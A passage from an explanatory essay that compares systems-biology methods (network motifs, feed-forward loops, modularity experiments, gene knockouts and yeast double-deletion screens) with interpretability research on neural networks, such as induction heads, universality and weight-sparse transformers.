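| Worm nerve cells | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
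| One logic chip (s15850) | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

Food webs, in which links run from predators to prey, had fewer feed-forward loops than expected by chance. Milo and colleagues suggested that information-processing networks share certain motifs, and that motifs may define "universal classes of networks". Two years later, in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues compared whole profiles of over- and underrepresented patterns and found that the gene networks of several microorganisms fell into one family.

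The 40 feedforward loops in *E. coli* come from only 22 systems, because one pair of transcription factors that jointly regulates five operons counts as five loops. Most of the loops also share members with other motifs, so they are not really separate building blocks. In 34 of the 40 loops, X's direct effect on Z had the same sign as its indirect effect through Y, which makes a loop "coherent". Shen-Orr and colleagues took this high proportion as a hint of functional design, but it fell as more of the network was mapped. In later data that Biocircuits' *Analysis of feedforward loops* reproduces, only about 55% of the loops are coherent.

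### A delay in one direction

Suppose X activates Y, and Z needs both X and Y. A signal switches X on, and the cell starts making Y at a constant rate while removing it at rate r. The amount of Y after time t is then Y(1 − e^(−rt)), where Y without the bracket is the steady level it eventually reaches. Z stays off until this amount reaches a threshold K, so

delay = (1/r) ln[1/(1 − K/Y)]

If K is half of Y, the delay is 0.69/r, the time the cell takes to lose half of any protein it has stopped making. If K is 90% of Y, the delay is 2.3/r. There is no such delay when the signal stops, because production of Z requires both X and Y and so ends as soon as X switches off, no matter how much Y is left. A loop like this should respond only to lasting signals.

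Shmoolik Mangan and colleagues tested the prediction in living cells in 2003. *E. coli* makes a small molecule called cAMP when glucose runs short, and cAMP activates the transcription factor CRP. The genes for digesting arabinose, another sugar, are at the end of a feed-forward loop in which CRP is X. The researchers disabled the lac repressor so that the lac genes, which also respond to CRP, could serve as a comparison without a loop. They used a fluorescent protein to measure how active each set of genes was.

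In the measurements that Biocircuits reproduces, the lac genes reached a tenth of their full level about 13 minutes after the cells received cAMP, while the arabinose genes took about 26. When the cAMP level dropped, both fell to half after about 33 minutes. The loop delayed the arabinose genes in switching on but not in switching off, as the equation predicts. This is better evidence that the loop has an effect than any Z score, because the delay would still occur if the pattern were rare.

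### Whether the baseline was fair

A Z score can only rule out the kind of randomness used to make the scrambled networks. In 2004 Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected that scrambling ignores where nerve cells are. Neighboring nerve cells are more likely to connect, so three cells close together will often form a triangle. The team simulated networks in which the chance of a link fell with distance, and some of the same patterns came out as motifs, although nothing had selected them for a function.

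The objection is strongest for the worm, whose Z of 3.7 was by far the lowest in the table. But if distance alone determined the wiring, closed cycles should be a third as common as feed-forward loops. Each of a triangle's three links can point either way, and of the eight possible arrangements, six are feed-forward loops and two are closed cycles. Shalev Itzkovitz and Uri Alon worked out such ratios in 2005 and reported that distance did not fully account for the motifs in networks of nerve cells.

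Distance matters less for genes, since transcription factors can travel through the cell. But evolution can also create patterns by accident. In 2006, Otto Cordero and Paulien Hogeweg simulated genomes in which genes were duplicated and regulatory sites appeared and disappeared at random. Feed-forward loops became common without any selection for them. In *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, Camas and Poyatos (2008) looked for a middle position and found that a transcription factor's tendency to form these loops depends on how many genes it regulates. Milo and colleagues had noted that the loops occur in unrelated gene systems, which suggests that they arose many times but doesn't show whether they arose because they were useful.

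### One wiring pattern, several functions

Even an undisputed motif may not reveal what a circuit does. In 2006 Piers Ingram, Michael Stumpf and Jaroslav Stark simulated the bi-fan, a motif in which two transcription factors each regulate the same two genes. Its behavior varied so much with the rates and other details that they found no characteristic function. In 2015 Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner examined nearly 17 million model circuits of three genes. The number of gene activity patterns that a single wiring structure could produce ranged from 12 to almost 30,000, and most patterns could come from more than one structure.

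The feed-forward loop has the same problem. Each of its three links can activate or repress, which gives eight types, and Z may need both inputs or only one. If either input is enough, Z switches on without delay but stays on for a while after the signal stops. Biocircuits describes a test by Shiraz Kalir and colleagues on genes that *E. coli* uses to build its flagella, the filaments it swims with. The output took about two hours to fall to 70% of its starting level with the whole loop in place, and less than one hour in mutants without Y.

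If X activates Z directly but also activates a repressor of Z, the output can rise quickly before the repressor catches up. *The incoherent feed-forward loop accelerates the response time of the gal system of Escherichia coli* (2006) found this faster response in the genes for digesting the sugar galactose, and the effect disappeared when the researchers disrupted the loop. The loop worked as predicted even though it sits inside several feedback loops. *The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes* (2008) described another possible function of the same wiring, in which the output is highest at an intermediate level of the signal.

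A wiring diagram greatly narrows the possible functions of a circuit once biologists know whether each link activates or represses its target and how the inputs combine, though critics are right that the diagram alone does not determine function. In *E. coli* and yeast, two of the eight types of feed-forward loop are also much more common than the rest. Someone who finds a new loop therefore has a good guess to test about what it does, though the guess will sometimes be wrong.

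### The universality claim for neural networks

Interpretability researchers openly borrowed this program. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, took the word "motif" from systems biology and suggested that studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying individual circuits. They also proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality. Their examples included curve detectors, which they had seen in several image models with different designs.

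"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" presents universality as a speculative claim. If it is true, researchers could work toward a periodic table of visual features, an image Kitano had used for gene circuits. Otherwise, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

### Induction heads

The best-known recurring circuit in language models completes repetitions. If a text contains "Ada Kowalski" and later "Ada" again, the circuit raises the probability of "Kowalski". Elhage and colleagues worked out how in 2021, using models with only two layers. An attention head in the first layer copies some information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Kowalski" also encodes that the previous token was "Ada". When the model reaches the second "Ada", a head in the next layer, called the induction head, uses this information to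 attend to "Kowalski" and copy it to the output.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They fed each model a repeated sequence of random tokens so that nothing memorized from training could help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence and made the model more likely to output that token next. This defines induction heads by their behavior, whereas biologists define a feed-forward loop by its wiring and then have to discover what it does.

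The induction heads appeared within a short stretch early in training. At the same time, the models suddenly got better at using earlier text, as measured by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. One-layer models did not show this jump, as expected if the circuit needs two layers. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could form the circuit, one-layer models showed the jump too. They therefore proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. Ablations supported this for small models, but the evidence for large ones was mostly that the heads and in-context learning developed together.

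The broader proposal has not held up so well. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt ablated heads in twelve language models. When a prompt gave a few examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", the models, especially the larger ones, relied mainly on other heads, which compute a code for the task (here, "give the opposite"). Many of these heads had started as induction heads and changed during training. Induction heads recur in nearly every language model examined so far, but their recurrence did not establish how much of the models' behavior depends on them.

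Induction heads can also work in more than one way. Elhage and colleagues described an alternative in which the model finds the earlier occurrence of the current token ("Ada"), retrieves its position and then moves one step forward. The usual version has the shape of a feed-forward loop, since information about the tokens reaches the induction head both directly and through the earlier head. But its function has nothing to do with delays or brief signals, so inferring it from the gene circuit would give the wrong answer.

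### The same method with different parts

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda designed a direct test in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They trained small networks to combine the operations of a mathematical group. One group consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Given two shuffles, the network has to name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other.

A representation translates each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing two shuffles in a row. The simplest useful representation is a single number, +1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, and richer ones use matrices with up to six rows. The researchers concluded that all their networks used one general method based on representations, but networks from different training runs used different representations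 and learned them in a different order. The key frequencies of the network that adds on a circle are a special case of these representations, and they also vary from run to run.

Chughtai and his co-authors called this mixed evidence, which seems fair. Their experiment supports the claim that networks converge on a family of solutions, but counts against the claim that a researcher can take the parts list from one network and use it on the next. Even the family is in some doubt, because Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same kind of task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded that neurons sort shuffles by simpler properties, such as where one particular card ends up. As with the Clock and the Pizza, whether two networks "do the same thing" partly depends on how abstractly one describes them.

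Larger models show a similar mixture. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through training in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. Individual heads sometimes lost their role to others, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and often reappeared in models of other sizes. In *Towards Universality* (2025), Junxuan Wang, Xuyang Ge and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They report that most features had a close counterpart in the other model and that Mamba also had induction circuits, except that it stored each token's information one position later.

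Circuits also recur within a model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits that GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI language model, uses for two tasks. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Ana and Luis left, Luis gave the keys to" with the right name. In the other, it reads a list of colored objects and gives the color of one of them. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. The model was 49.6% accurate on the color task, and when the researchers adjusted four heads to behave more as they did in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This improvement is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because adjusting heads that were merely active in both tasks would not be expected to correct the model's errors on one of them.

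### Randomized baselines for circuits

A figure like 78% is hard to judge without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads. Suppose each of two circuits uses 30 of them (an invented number). If the heads were chosen at random, the circuits would share 30²/384 on average, or between two and three. But some heads may be useful for almost every task. If each circuit takes half its heads from the same 20 busy ones, the expected overlap rises to about twelve. Allowing for busy heads is the same correction that raised the expected number of loops in *E. coli* from 1.8 to 7.

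Claudia Shi and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), compared six circuits from the literature with random circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand passed their tests, while circuits discovered in trained models passed to varying degrees. Wes Gurnee and colleagues, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), compared neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point. They subtracted the similarity obtained with random mixtures of neurons and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had a consistent counterpart in the other models.

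In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić reexamined the claim that, as models grow, they come to represent the world in the same way. They found that common similarity scores rise with a network's size even without any real agreement. Once they corrected for this using shuffled data as a baseline, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbors remained.

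None of these studies applies the biologists' test of whether a particular wiring pattern occurs more often than it would by chance. *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (Matteo Zambra, Amos Maritan and Alberto Testolin, 2020) applied it to small, simple networks. Both training and the choice of starting weights changed which motifs appeared, so a motif in one of these networks does not necessarily reflect what the network had learned. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of the circuits in a large language model.

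Such a survey would need a carefully chosen baseline. Connections between the parts of a transformer vary in strength rather than being present or absent, so the counts would depend on the cutoff researchers chose. Information also flows only from earlier layers to later ones within one pass through the model, which rules out closed cycles. Any three parts in different layers that all connect to one another therefore form a feed-forward loop. The residual stream makes such triangles common by letting each layer read directly from all the earlier ones. If researchers made the baseline by scrambling connections without regard to layers, the feed-forward loop would stand out as a motif in every language model, including untrained ones, for the same reason that crowded nerve cells form triangles.

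## Experiments on when evolved and trained systems become modular

Motifs involve only three or four parts. To understand a large network piece by piece, a researcher also needs it to divide into bigger units that she can study more or less separately, as a mechanic can repair a car's brakes without thinking about its radio. Modularity is the degree to which a system divides this way, with dense links inside the units and few between them. Essays by Herbert Simon and François Jacob give quite different impressions of how much modularity to expect.

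### Watchmakers and tinkerers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that the complex systems that last are mostly those built from stable sub-assemblies. In his parable, two watchmakers make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

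Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted. Tempus needs 1,000 uninterrupted steps, and the probability of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. He takes about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch. Hora has to complete 111 units of ten, which takes about 1,170 steps, so he is roughly 2,000 times faster. The summary *Architecture of Complexity* gives the usual figure of 4,000, which comes from a rougher estimate of the wasted work.

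Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. According to Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, interactions within a subsystem are stronger than those between subsystems, so each part behaves almost independently in the short run. In an office building, for example, the temperature evens out within a room much faster than between rooms, so an engineer can predict how the building cools overnight using one temperature per room. Near-decomposability allows coarse-graining even when the parts are not alike.

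Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, compared natural selection to a tinkerer. An engineer chooses parts to suit a plan, while a tinkerer uses whatever is lying around, such as an old bicycle wheel to make a roulette wheel (quoted in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?*, 2017). Jacob's biological examples included the lung, which evolved from part of the esophagus. People can choke because food and air still share a passage. Engineers call such a clumsy but workable solution a kludge.

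Both men could be right about the same organism. Stable parts are quicker to evolve, but selection can also give an existing part a second function if that helps, which blurs the boundaries between parts. Researchers can use simulated evolution to find out which conditions favor modules.

### A score for modularity

The usual measure, Q, compares the links inside groups with the number expected by chance:

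Q = sum over groups of [links inside/L − (group degree/2L)²]

Here L is the total number of links, and a group's degree is the number of link ends attached to its members. Two triangles joined by one link have L = 7. Each triangle has three links inside it and seven link ends, so treating each as a group gives Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. Putting all six points in one group gives 0, and moving the point at one end of the joining link into the other triangle's group gives 0.12. A program searches for the division with the highest Q. Even a random network's best division has a positive score, so researchers have to compare the result with scores from randomized networks, as they do for motifs.

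Q measures only how modular a network's wiring is. A network can also be modular in function, meaning that it has groups of parts that matter for one task and not for others. A third property is whether people can describe what a module does. Modules in the wiring may not have separate functions, and a module can have its own function that people can't explain. Many claims about modularity rest on evidence for only one of these three properties.

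### Goals that change in parts

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported in 2005 that changing goals can produce modules. They evolved small networks by repeatedly copying the most successful ones with random changes. In one task, a network received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both sides. When this goal stayed fixed, the evolved networks were not modular. The researchers then switched the goal every 20 generations between detecting a pattern on both sides and detecting one on either side. Under these changing goals, the networks evolved a group of neurons for each side and a small final part that combined their answers, and only the final part had to change at each switch. Kashtan and Alon called these modularly varying goals, because the overall goal changes while its subgoals stay the same.

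There is some evidence from nature that changing environments promote modularity. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* found that bacterial species from more changeable environments tended to have more modular networks of chemical reactions. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* offers a different explanation for modularity, which doesn't require the environment to change over time. When one set of genes has to produce several patterns of activity, for instance in different organs, modules let evolution add a new pattern without disturbing the old ones.

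Other researchers have had trouble getting modules from changing goals. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites that kept changing each other's goals, and modularity did not increase under any settings, even when only half the genes took part in the contest. A group that repeated the eight-pixel experiment in 2022, with a simpler method of choosing parents, got non-modular networks under both fixed and switching goals. One possible reason is that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favors networks that are good at that particular switch, and these need not be modular.

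The evidence from gradient descent is limited. In one small test, a network took two handwritten digits side by side as input and was trained to predict either their sum or a weighted sum whose weights changed every ten passes through the data. If separate parts of the network process the two digits, replacing one digit should leave much of the network's activity unchanged. Replacing one digit changed the activity by about 0.68 of its typical size with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the varying goal, a reduction of about a fifth. Each figure comes from roughly four runs, and the experimenter was unhappy with the measure.

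Whether a network becomes modular may also depend on how its weights change. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals lead to modular networks when mutations multiply a connection's weight by a random number, but not when they add a random number to it. Multiplying a weight of 0.001 by a number close to 1 leaves it near zero, so unused connections stay weak, whereas adding random amounts soon makes them stronger again. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, which could be one reason it seldom separates tasks unless the training setup encourages it to.

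### When connections cost something

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) proposed a simpler cause. Nerve fibers take material and energy to build and run, so selection should favor shorter and fewer connections, and modules might be a side effect. They used the eight-pixel task with the fixed goal of finding patterns on both sides. In half of their 100 runs, selection rewarded only correct answers. In the other half, it also favored networks whose connections had a smaller total squared length. After 25,000 generations, they compared the best network from each run.

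| Result | Correct answers only | Connection cost added |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right inputs in different groups | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Separate neurons that solve the left and right halves perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |

The connection cost also made networks more adaptable. Clune and colleagues took networks that performed the "both sides" task perfectly and changed the goal to "either side". Networks evolved with a connection cost typically needed 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for those evolved without one. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also produce modules made of smaller modules, as in Hora's watches.

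The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separate halves, in which networks had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Even among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular. A high Q may therefore show only that a network has few connections, and the bottom two rows of the table are better evidence of functional modules.

*Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) shows the same gap between wiring and function. Only 22% of the winning networks split the task into left and right when evolution favored a high Q directly, compared with 92% when it favored that particular split.

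### A circuit with parts that were not connected

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is probably the best laboratory example of tinkering. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), he evolved the settings of 100 cells on a reprogrammable chip to make a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the signal, but Thompson provided none. He tested every candidate on the real chip rather than in a simulation, so evolution could use any physical property of the silicon.

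After several thousand generations the circuit worked. Thompson then fixed cells at constant values one after another to find which ones it needed. Some of the necessary cells had no path of connections to the output, so they must have affected the others through some physical side effect that a wiring diagram would not show. The circuit also worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

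Such surprises are less likely in trained networks, because their parts interact only through the arithmetic that the weights define, but they still happen. In 2017, Jakob Foerster at OpenAI evolved a network whose layers were all mathematically linear, which should have made it no more capable than a single layer. It did better because its numbers were so small that the computer rounded some of them to zero, which made the layers nonlinear.

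### Clusters in trained networks

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for modules in ordinary trained networks. They treated the size of each weight as the strength of a link and searched for groups of neurons with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. The trained networks were usually more clusterable than untrained ones. They were also often more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights, so the sizes of the weights alone could not explain the result. However, Filan has reportedly found no modularity beyond chance using a different measure.

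Clusters in the wiring also need not have separate functions. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) by joining two networks with a varying number of connections. The two networks reliably specialized in different parts of the task only when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) searched for the weights that a network needs for a given function. Its main finding was that common networks fail to reuse their parts. For example, a network that has to add two separate pairs of numbers may learn addition twice, with different weights for each pair, whereas an engineer would write one routine and call it twice.

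### Why ordinary training mixes signals

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks on a task that was about as separable as possible, in which each of four outputs depended on only one of four inputs. Gradient descent still mixed the four signals in the hidden layers and unmixed them before the output. Far more solutions mix the signals than keep them separate, and nothing in ordinary training favors the separate ones.

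Developers often penalize large weights during training, but the usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which mixing signals does not increase. Suppose two neurons each carry one signal to its own output. Their outgoing weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the squares add up to 2. If each neuron carries a mixture of the two signals instead, outgoing weights of (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) can unmix them, and the squares still add up to 2. If the penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, it is 2 for the separate version and 2.83 for the mixed one.

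Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, compared the two penalties on a network that learned five calculations at once, including a + b, ab and a(a + b). They measured how much each weight mattered for each calculation, then kept the weights most important for one calculation and silenced the rest. With the penalty on sizes, the subnetworks that remained were small, and they still did their own calculation well but were worse at the others. The penalty on squares gave larger subnetworks that did their own calculation less well.

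Shi and colleagues measured how specialized the weights were. The deepest hidden layer scored 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, while the earliest layer stayed much more mixed. They also rebuilt one learned calculation by connecting the extracted subnetworks in a new way, without retraining. This is good evidence that the subnetworks function as modules, though only in small networks on simple tasks.

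Qian and colleagues produced modules by adding noise that grows with a neuron's activity, as it does in many nerve cells. Noise of constant size did not work, because on average it has the same effect as penalizing the squares of the weights. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but the answers less accurate. The training data the method needed also grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task, which could be a serious obstacle for language because it has a great many parts.

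Artificial neurons have no physical positions, so penalizing long connections requires giving each neuron a position first. *Growing Brains* (2023) did both in networks trained on 20 tasks from cognition research, and neurons that served the same tasks ended up near one another. Penalizing only the sizes of the weights did not have this effect. For a given number of connections, the networks performed about equally well with either penalty.

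In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), penalizing connections led game-playing networks to form separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, which people can easily describe. When the researchers kept increasing the penalty, performance eventually collapsed.

These methods do not give the same modules every time. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) trained networks on modular addition with a penalty on long connections. Changing the starting weights by about a millionth noticeably changed the final connections, although most modules stayed in the same places. Sparse autoencoders have a more severe version of this problem.

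### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took sparsity much further. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

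One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this record to the end of the text.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This strongly supports their description, because the error would be hard to predict without knowing about the average.

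The bracket circuit is still not a module in terms of its wiring. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and some smaller components add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without first choosing the task. Simon's near-decomposability requires weak links between a part and its surroundings, and this circuit can be described without meeting that condition.

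In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many of the remaining weights a person could describe without choosing a task first. They switched off one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where in the text the weight mattered. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half the text. It also had to work reliably on new text.

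| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. Some of these may need longer descriptions, or may make sense only in combination with other weights.

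### What modularity would take in a language model

Ordinary language models lack most of the conditions that produced modules in these experiments. Training penalizes their weights equally, whichever neurons they connect. The residual stream lets distant layers connect with no greater penalty than neighboring ones. The common penalty on squared weights does not discourage mixing.

A language model's training text combines the same skills in many ways. Arithmetic, for example, appears in recipes, invoices and physics homework. This resembles modularly varying goals, but the model trains on all these combinations together and does not have to be rewired when the subject changes. The specialization hypothesis fits better, because a single set of weights has to respond differently to different prompts without getting worse at what it already does. That gives some reason to expect functional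 modules, but much less reason to expect clean boundaries in the wiring.

Economic pressure could add a real connection cost, because moving data between chips takes time and energy. Developers already use mixture-of-experts models to save computation. The experts are wired as modules by design, but Béna and Goodman's experiment suggests that this does not guarantee that each one handles a subject or skill a person would recognize.

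Imposing modularity did little harm to performance in several of the small experiments, and Clune and colleagues' networks even performed better with it. For language models, however, Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Better methods should reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect it to close. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and large language models have many billions.

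A developer could instead try to isolate only the capabilities that matter most for safety. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to let chosen training examples change only a chosen region of the network, so that the developer can later remove what that region learned. The developer has to know in advance which capabilities to isolate and which examples teach them. The method should also work less well when a harmful skill shares most of its parts with harmless ones. For example, to answer a pharmacist's questions, a chatbot needs much of the knowledge it would use to forge a prescription, such as drug names and usual doses.

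## Experiments that remove parts one at a time

A researcher can test whether a harmful skill shares parts with a harmless one by switching off a part and seeing which skills get worse. Geneticists do much the same in a knockout, where they delete a gene. If a system can no longer do something without a part, they infer that the part contributes to it, and if nothing changes, they infer that the part is not needed.

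Removing a part may change nothing even when the system needs it. A hospital without its backup generator runs normally until the power fails. Removing a part can also stop something that the part doesn't do itself. Cutting a radio's power cord stops the music, although the cord neither finds the station nor makes the sound. To see how misleading removals can be, several scientists have considered machines that people already understand.

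### A radio in the hands of biologists

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred parts, knowing only that it should play music. They buy many working radios and remove one part at a time. One biologist finds a wire without which the radio is silent. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which the biologists name the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that the radio needs, and shows that the radio can play without the rod. The biologists argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two parts is necessary.

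An engineer would probably recognize two antennas for different wavebands. Every experiment in the story gives a correct result, but the conclusions are wrong because they leave out the position of the switch.

Lazebnik conceded that this approach could repair a radio with one burned-out part. It would probably fail if several adjustable parts were slightly out of tune, since none would look damaged or be wrongly connected. He wanted biologists to adopt something like an engineer's circuit diagram, which gives each component's value as well as its connections. His story is an illustration rather than evidence, because he invented both the biologists and their results.

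### A microprocessor with one transistor missing

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip in an early Atari game console, which other engineers had reconstructed from photographs. They disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two.

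Someone could call a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", but that would be wrong. It belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and a different game might need it too. Jonas and Kording also tried other standard methods from neuroscience:

| Method | What it returned | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
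| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors that closely followed brightness | The ones examined had no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some correct links and some errors | In one game, the method missed a real link |
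| Summarizing all activity with six signals | Signals that followed the chip's clock and its reading and writing of memory | Both are real, but they explain little of how the chip computes |

None of this came close to what a computer science student learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and repeats.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs from a chip in many ways, and that starting a game involves many operations at once. The same experiment might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They still think methods for studying brains should work on a simpler system that researchers can measure perfectly.

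The choice of games is a bigger problem for the comparison with neural networks. Donkey Kong differs from Space Invaders mainly because of the program on the cartridge, and the chip is built to run either, so nobody should expect to find the difference by damaging the chip. In a neural network, the learned behavior is in the weights, which determine what the ablated parts do. The microprocessor test is therefore harder than the task interpretability researchers face.

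The size of the removed part also matters. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a fictional researcher who studies computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display. Jonas and Kording agree that removing a whole graphics chip could roughly separate functions, but they deny that locating a function amounts to understanding it. They seem right, since the fictional researcher still does not know how a video card draws a picture.

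### Deleting yeast genes in pairs

Geneticists have deleted nearly every one of the about 6,000 genes in baker's yeast, one per strain. Guri Giaever and colleagues described the collection in 2002. Yeast can survive the loss of any one of more than 80% of its genes, according to *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models*, where this is interpreted as a sign of widespread redundancy.

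Some of those genes may be unnecessary only under favorable laboratory conditions. In 2008 Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under hundreds of chemical and environmental stresses, and 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one condition. Redundancy therefore only partly explains why single deletions have so little effect.

Deleting two genes together is a more direct test of redundancy. Let W be the growth of a mutant strain divided by the growth of normal yeast. Geneticists define the interaction between genes a and b as

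e = W_ab − W_a W_b

The product W_a W_b is the double mutant's expected growth if each deletion slows the yeast by the same percentage whether or not the other gene is present. Suppose yeast without a grows at 0.9 of the normal rate and yeast without b at 0.8. The double mutant should then grow at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it grows at 0.3, then e = 0.3 − 0.72 = −0.42. This large negative value suggests that in each single mutant, the remaining gene had been compensating for the missing one.

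A positive value often means that two genes serve the same pathway, because once deleting one gene has broken the pathway, deleting the other does no further harm. If deleting either gene reduces growth to 0.8 and deleting both also gives 0.8, then e = 0.8 − 0.64 = +0.16.

Early screens of this kind found 291 interactions among 204 genes, and later ones tested 5.4 million pairs, according to *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering*. In 2016 Michael Costanzo and colleagues published a map based on about 23 million pairs, of which roughly 550,000 interacted negatively and 350,000 positively, or about one pair in 25. *mSphere of Influence*, a commentary on their work, points out that essential genes had especially many interactions, which no study of single genes could have revealed.

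Genes involved in similar processes tend to have similar lists of partners, so the map helps biologists guess what an unfamiliar gene does. But the map describes each interaction with a single number for growth. From an interaction of −0.42, a biologist can tell that two genes' functions overlap, but not how. When Sake van Wageningen and colleagues measured the activity of other genes in double mutants, they found that the same two deletions could interact in one way for some genes and in another way for others.

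### Traits with thousands of small causes

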